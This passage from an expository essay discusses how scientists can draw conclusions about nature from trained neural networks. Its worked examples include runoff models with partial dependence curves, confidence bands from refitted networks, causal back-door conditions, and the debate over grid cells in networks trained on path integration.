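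Cleeton and Sarkisov argue that chemists can learn design rules from the changes made during the search. The two rules they report agree with known physics, which suggests that the network learned something sensible. But a search can change several things at once. If a new linker is longer and contains bromine, the final heat capacity doesn't show how much each change contributed. A chemist could keep the length fixed and replace the bromine with chlorine, then fluorine, to get a response curve of heat capacity against that atom's mass.

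Cleeton and Sarkisov report no synthesis, so the evidence for the designs is entirely computational. They recomputed the heat capacities with the same machine-learning model that supplied the training data, so any error in that model would affect both the training data and the check. They checked the attraction between crystal and carbon dioxide with molecular simulations, which are more independent, and the improvement was smaller. They suggest that this property depends on the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms, which the strings leave out.

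Many of the linkers might also be impossible to use. Cleeton and Sarkisov found that almost all the linkers designed for high heat capacity were feasible to make according to one common score, but the researchers expected specialists to doubt that some of the crystals would be stable. When they added a penalty based on another score, which estimates the number of reaction steps, the linkers became simpler and the predicted heat capacities hardly changed.

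Other design methods have already led to real crystals. *System of agentic AI for the discovery of metal–organic frameworks* reports the synthesis of four frameworks designed by a system that combines a language model, a diffusion model and quantum-mechanical calculations. The system generated hundreds of thousands of candidate structures and checks whether chemists could make each candidate. The study doesn't test the linkers found by activation maximisation.

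## From a picture of the network to a claim about nature

Suppose that a partial dependence curve shows predicted runoff rising with the wetness of the soil, and a hydrologist concludes that irrigating a field will increase the runoff from the next storm. The curve supports this conclusion only if four claims are all true:

| Claim | What can make it false | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The curve describes the network | An average that hides opposite individual curves | More runs of the network |
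| The network describes the relation in the data | Model bias, an unlucky training sample, missing combinations of inputs | Accuracy on held-back records, refitted networks, other types of model |
| The relation holds beyond the sample | A new place, climate or policy | Records from the new conditions |
| The relation is causal | A common cause that the inputs leave out | Knowledge of the process, experiments |

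Experiments on neurons and designed DNA can test a causal claim directly. Climate scientists and hydrologists can seldom run comparable experiments, so they have to support each claim separately.

Accuracy on held-back records is weak evidence of accuracy under new conditions, because those records usually come from the same places and years as the training data. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital's policy was to send those patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. The relation was real and would presumably have held for new patients under the same policy. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have changed the policy that produced the relation, putting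 patients with asthma in danger.

### What a partial dependence curve estimates

A curve can only be wrong about the data if there is a right curve to compare it with. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, define one by replacing the fitted network $\hat f$ with the true function $f$, which gives the average outcome for each combination of inputs:

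$$\text{PD}_f(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(v,\; X_{-j})\big].$$

Here $X_{-j}$ stands for all the inputs except input $j$. The definition suits networks that minimise the squared error, because the average outcome is the best predictor under squared error. A network that minimises the absolute error approximates the median instead. For runoff, where a few floods raise the average far above the median, the two networks could have quite different curves.

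Suppose the runoff function is the true one and rain and wetness are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. The true partial dependence on rain is then the curve $r^2/2$ given earlier, which is 0.32 at $r = 0.8$ and 0.5 at $r = 1$. An estimate can miss these values for several reasons.

*Model bias* is an error that remains after averaging over all possible training samples. If the hydrologist fits a model that is linear in both inputs, the best fit has a partial dependence of about $0.5r - 0.08$. This gives negative runoff when there is no rain and 0.42 instead of 0.5 at $r = 1$, and more records would not correct these errors. A neural network can represent the threshold, but penalties on its weights or too small a training sample can still bias it.

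*Training variation* comes from the particular records in the sample. Another year of measurements would lead to other weights and another curve.

*Averaging over finite data* adds an error even if the network is perfect. With only the four runoff days used earlier, the true function gives a partial dependence of 0.30 at $r = 0.8$ instead of 0.32.

At any value $v$, bias and training variation together give the expected squared error

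$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{PD}_f - \text{PD}_{\hat f})^2\big] = \big(\text{PD}_f - \mathbb{E}[\text{PD}_{\hat f}]\big)^2 + \text{Var}\big[\text{PD}_{\hat f}\big],$$

where the expectations on both sides run over the networks that different training samples would produce. Molnar and colleagues prove that if the predictions have no bias, the partial dependence has none either. Unfortunately, bias is difficult to test for, because the true function is unknown.

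### Confidence bands from refitted networks

Training variation is easier to measure. The user repeatedly draws a training sample from the records, fits a new network to it and computes the curve on the remaining records. With $m$ refits, the estimate at $v$ is the average of the $m$ curves, written $\overline{\text{PD}}(v)$, and its estimated variance is

$$\hat V(v) = \left(\frac{1}{m} + c\right)\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\big(\text{PD}_d(v) - \overline{\text{PD}}(v)\big)^2.$$

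If every refit used fresh data, $c$ would be 0. In practice the refits share records, which makes their curves more alike than curves from separate studies would be. Molnar and colleagues therefore set $c$ to the number of records used for the curve divided by the number used for training. The 95% band is the average plus or minus $\sqrt{\hat V}$ times a value from the $t$-distribution, which is 2.14 for 15 refits.

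The correction widens the band considerably. Suppose each of 15 refits trains on 63.2% of the records, so $c$ is 0.58, and the curves at $r = 0.8$ average 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The band then runs from 0.31 to 0.35 without the correction and from 0.26 to 0.40 with it.

Molnar and colleagues tested the bands on simulated data, using linear models, decision trees and random forests. Uncorrected 95% bands contained the right value 33% to 59% of the time, compared with 80% to 98% for corrected ones. Adding more refits narrowed the bands but made them less reliable, because refits on the same records can't keep adding new information. The researchers recommend about 15 refits.

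However, the "right value" in this test was the average curve over many refits, not the true partial dependence. A linear model of the runoff data would have a narrow band around the wrong curve. The band therefore measures how much the result depends on the sample, but does not measure bias.

They also fitted a random forest to data on 918 people to predict heart disease. A single forest gave a curve with a small bump around the age of 50, using a version of partial dependence that accounts for correlations between inputs. Averaging over refits smoothed the bump and widened the band, but the strong rise around 55 remained. A researcher with only one forest might have looked for a medical explanation of the bump.

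### Equally accurate networks with different curves

Refitting one kind of network may still miss other functions that fit the data just as well. Take the four runoff days again, on which rain and wetness were equal. Each of the following functions predicts all four days perfectly, but their partial dependence on rain differs:

| Function | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
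| max(0, r + s − 1) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| max(0, 2r − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| max(0, 2s − 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The records can't show whether runoff depends on rain, on wetness or on both. The function the network learns therefore depends on other things, such as the penalties used in training and the random starting weights. As in the El Niño example, a penalty on squared weights would probably make every refit split the effect equally between rain and wetness. The refits would then agree closely, and the band would be narrow because of the penalty, whatever runoff actually depends on.

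Molnar and colleagues mention an alternative, the *Rashomon set* of all models with similar, nearly optimal accuracy. Nobody can list every such network, but a user can sample the set by varying the architecture, the penalties and the type of model as well as the training records. Zhao and Hastie did something similar on a small scale with fuel economy data for 398 car models. They fitted a random forest and two other tree-based models, and plotted the partial dependence on acceleration for each. All three effects were small, but the trend differed between models.

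A good report of the spread would state how accurate a model had to be for inclusion, how many models qualified and how they differed. It would plot all their curves, or at least the highest and lowest value at each point, since an average would hide the disagreement. For the runoff functions, the values at $r = 0.8$ range from 0.2 to 0.6 and one curve is flat, so the data do not determine the separate effect of rain. The spread also shows which new record would help most. On a day with $r = 0.9$ and $s = 0.4$, the functions predict 0.3, 0.8 and 0, so a single measurement could distinguish them.

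### When partial dependence equals a causal effect

Even if every accurate model gave the same curve, it might not show what would happen if someone changed the input. Zhao and Hastie point out that partial dependence has the same formula as a standard result in causal inference, Judea Pearl's *back-door adjustment*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid \text{do}(X_j = v)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X_j = v,\; X_{-j}\big]\Big].$$

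The left side is the average outcome if someone set input $j$ to $v$ in every case. On the right, the inner average is what a good network predicts, and the outer average runs over the recorded values of the other inputs, exactly as in partial dependence. The equation holds under two conditions:

- None of the other inputs is an effect of input $j$.
- The other inputs block every *back-door path* between input $j$ and the outcome. Roughly, this means that they account for all the common causes of the two.

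The records must also contain enough of the combinations that the average uses, since otherwise the network has to guess the inner average.

The earlier example of trees that are bare in the wet winter months shows how a common cause distorts the curve. Suppose that wet soil adds 2 mm of runoff on any day and bare trees add 3 mm. Half of 100 recorded days fall in winter. The soil is wet on 40 of the 50 winter days but on only 10 of the 50 summer days. Two networks, one with the season as an input and one without it, learn the average runoff correctly:

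| Inputs | Partial dependence, dry soil | Partial dependence, wet soil | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetness and season | 1.5 mm | 3.5 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Wetness only | 0.6 mm | 4.4 mm | 3.8 mm |

Only the network with both inputs gives the true effect of 2 mm. The network given only wetness includes part of the effect of the trees, because 80% of the wet days were in winter, compared with 20% of the dry days. Its predictions are correct averages for someone who knows only the wetness, so testing them on similar days would not reveal the problem.

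Adding inputs can also make the curve misleading. Suppose wet soil increases runoff only by raising the water table, and the network receives both soil wetness and the water table level as inputs. Partial dependence changes the wetness but keeps the recorded water table, so the prediction stays the same. The curve is therefore flat, even though wetting the soil would increase runoff.

Zhao and Hastie found a real example in data on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Prices were generally higher further from the city's employment centres. But in a random forest that also received the crime rate and other features of each area, the individual curves fell with distance, mostly close to the centres. Both results could be right, because moving further out may raise prices overall, for example through lower crime, while buyers would still pay more for the closer of two otherwise identical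 areas. A reader who doesn't know which inputs are effects of distance can't tell whether the curve shows the total effect of distance or only the effect with those inputs held fixed.

"Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models" lists three requirements for a causal reading: a model that predicts well, knowledge of the causal structure, and a suitable plot such as partial dependence. The usual accuracy tests can check only the first. The paper adds that these plots should suggest causal hypotheses rather than replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

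Claims about the network itself can also be confounded. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* notes that many causal explanations of networks assume no unmeasured confounding, an assumption that fails when the explanation uses high-level features instead of pixels. For example, photographs with grass are more likely to contain cows, so a network's higher score for "cow" on those photographs doesn't show that it responds to grass.

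### Grid cells in networks that navigate

Refitting works for an output such as runoff because every network has the same output. Hidden units don't correspond in this way, because the seventeenth unit of one network may do something different from the seventeenth unit of another. Researchers can instead count how often trained networks develop any unit with a particular kind of response, and a dispute about navigation is largely about that count.

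A *grid cell* is a neuron in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region next to the hippocampus. It fires when the animal is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern. A map of the cell's firing is a response function of two inputs, the animal's coordinates. Many neuroscientists think that grid cells help with *path integration*, keeping track of one's position by adding up movements.

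In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM on path integration. Some units in a later layer developed maps resembling those of grid cells. If this happened in most networks that learned the task, it would suggest that the brain has grid cells because they are a good solution to path integration.

One objection is that the maps may not be very grid-like. Researchers commonly score a map by comparing it with rotated copies of itself, because a hexagonal pattern matches itself after a 60-degree rotation but not after a 30-degree one. Smoothed random noise also has blobs with a typical spacing, and some of these blobs will form a rough hexagon by chance. If 5% of noise maps scored above the threshold for a grid cell, a layer of 500 units that had learned nothing would contain about 25 "grid cells". *If Grid Cells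 are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of grid-cell theories, describes units of this kind as "somewhat griddy" and cites Sorscher and colleagues' concern that they are no more grid-like than filtered noise.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, questioned the wider inference by training recurrent networks with many different settings. They report that the networks almost always learned path integration but almost never developed grid-like maps. The exceptions needed target outputs that the researchers had chosen and finely tuned to produce such maps, and even then the units lacked key properties of biological grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore argue that the earlier results may owe more to implementation choices than to any fundamental truth about the brain.

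The target outputs matter because these networks usually learn to predict the activity of simulated *place cells*, neurons that each fire mainly at one place. A researcher has to choose the shape of that activity. One choice is a single bump, and another is a *difference of Gaussians*, a narrow bump minus a wider one. If the bumps have widths $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and equal total weight, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency $k$ in the target is

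$$e^{-\sigma_1^2 k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_2^2 k^2/2}.$$

A single bump is strongest at $k = 0$, so it favours no particular spacing. The difference between two bumps is 0 there and peaks at a higher frequency. When $\sigma_2$ is twice $\sigma_1$, the peak corresponds to a wavelength of about 6.5 times $\sigma_1$. Training then favours outputs built from patterns with that spacing, so the researcher in effect selected the spacing along with the target. The formula doesn't explain why the patterns should be hexagonal rather than square, which must depend on further conditions.

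Sorscher, Nayebi and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022), which looks for minimal constraints that lead to grid cells, cites both the criticism and the reply. The reply's title shifts the question from how often grid cells appear to the conditions under which they do. This is reasonable, because a count depends on which settings the researchers include. If a theory correctly predicts which targets lead to grid cells, the failures support it as much as the successes do. But unlike the original claim, such a theory holds that path integration leads to grid cells only under certain conditions, and neuroscientists then have to find out whether the brain meets them. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that the assumptions and targets are biologically plausible.

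Later work has not settled the matter. The 2026 review views trained path integrators favourably, citing recurrent networks that learned to predict difference-of-Gaussian place cells and developed a group of grid cells with aligned axes. Tang, Barron and Bogacz later supported this result. The review also notes limitations in other models: an early network by Cueva and Wei often produced square grids, and Whittington and colleagues built the separate groups of grid cells into their network's design. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) cites a 2023 article from Fiete's own group whose title reports that self-supervised learning generates several groups of grid cells, so Fiete was hardly objecting that networks can never form them.

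Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like responses in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They take this as support for the idea that grids are an effective code in general. It also weakens the link to path integration, because a pattern that appears without the task is poor evidence that the task produced it. A unit can also have a clear map without performing the function that the map suggests. Another article that *The Principle of Isomorphism* cites reports in its title that a different type of cell, "but not grid cells", is responsible for path integration in virtual agents.

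The networks therefore support the claim that some combinations of task, target and constraints produce grid-like units. They are much weaker evidence that the brain has grid cells because it needs them for path integration.

### Why an expected picture is weak evidence

Banino and colleagues knew what grid cells looked like before they examined their network, just as climate scientists knew what El Niño looked like. A match with expectations is reassuring, but its value depends on how easily a match could have arisen anyway. By Bayes' rule, a match multiplies the odds that the network has learned the relation by

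$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{learned})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{not learned})}.$$

Suppose that a picture matches expectations with a probability of 90% if the network has learned the relation and 20% if it has not. Researchers who produce several independent pictures and publish the best one will find a match more often in both cases:

| Pictures produced | At least one match, learned | At least one match, not learned | Ratio |
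|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 2.0 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 89% | 1.1 |

Someone who started with even odds should be 82% confident after a single picture that matched, but only 53% confident if it was the best of ten. Real pictures of one network are not independent, so ten of them may give fewer than ten independent chances of a match. But even a researcher acting in good faith can also choose between hundreds of units, several layers, different starting points and any strength of penalty, and may stop adjusting the settings when the picture looks right.

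*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the problem to the replication crisis in psychology, where questionable research practices led to many false positives. (The title refers to a brain scan in which a dead salmon seemed to react to photographs, because the analysis tested thousands of locations without correcting for chance.) Psychologists responded to the crisis by registering their analyses in advance, using larger samples and correcting for multiple comparisons. The same remedies would suit pictures of networks. A researcher could write down the expected picture, the unit and the settings beforehand, then report every picture produced.

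Control networks would also help. If experts find pictures from a network trained on shuffled labels plausible too, the plausibility comes from the method or the data rather than from anything the network learned about the labels.

### What would justify the inference

Philosophers disagree about whether a network's complexity is itself an obstacle to learning from it. Sullivan (2020), as summarised by Freiesleben and colleagues, argues that it is not, and that scientists can gain knowledge of the world from a complex model as long as they can assess its *link uncertainty*, the uncertainty about how the model connects to the phenomenon. This condition fits the climate and navigation examples well. Decades of outside research connect a map of El Niño to the real ocean, whereas the two sides in the navigation debate dispute the connection between a trained path integrator and the brain. However,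 Sullivan's condition doesn't provide a way to measure link uncertainty.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose a procedure for one kind of question that starts from the phenomenon instead of the plot. The scientist first states the question as a quantity, such as the average mathematics grade of pupils with a given grade in Portuguese. The scientist then shows that an ideal model would determine this quantity, perhaps with extra knowledge about how the inputs vary together. After that, the scientist estimates the quantity with the trained network and real data, and calculates the uncertainty. They call a method that meets these requirements a *property descriptor*.

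For the grades, the right curve averages the predictions on actual records. It rises only between grades of about 8 and 17. Few pupils scored below 8, and the confidence band is wide there, so the flat part below 8 may not reflect real pupils. The curve also shows only an association. Ordinary partial dependence would come closer to answering a causal question if the back-door conditions held, so the scientist has to choose the question before the curve.

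Their approach leaves little room for prototypes of hidden units. They argue that only the network as a whole represents the phenomenon, and that analysing its individual elements is hopeless for scientific inference. Their example is a unit in an image classifier that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. They also cite findings that changing such a unit usually doesn't affect the prediction in the way its supposed meaning implies. This seems too strong as a general rule, since some units may pass that test, but it rightly places the burden of proof on those who interpret a unit. The argument doesn't apply to prototypes of outputs, such as the predicted firing of a recorded neuron, because these outputs have a definite counterpart in nature.

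Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, focus more on the kind of claim researchers make than on the kind of model they use. They argue, mainly through the examples of attribution maps and single-neuron studies, that researchers rely too much on intuition. They consider intuition a good starting point, but think researchers should turn it into a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. The claim "This unit represents position" is too vague to refute, because almost any map that varies with position would agree with it.

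More recent work accepts much of this criticism but shows that it is hard to answer. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal studies of networks come closer to the standard, though their hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. It recommends a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for success or failure. In a guide to scores that rate each input's importance, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2025) still list full statistical inference from such models as a goal for future research. *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning* argues that scientists can obtain causal explanations from models built for causal inference, or by extracting a causal model from a predictive one, but not by using a standard predictive model as if it were built for causal inference.

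A claim about grid cells that met these demands might make two predictions. The first is that at least half of the networks trained on path integration, with settings drawn at random from a published range, will contain more grid-like units than smoothed noise would produce. The second is that switching those units off will increase the error in estimated position more than switching off the same number of other units. Either prediction could fail, and a researcher could register both before training the first network. If both held, the result would still apply only to networks, and a claim about animals would need the corresponding experiment on grid cells in the brain.
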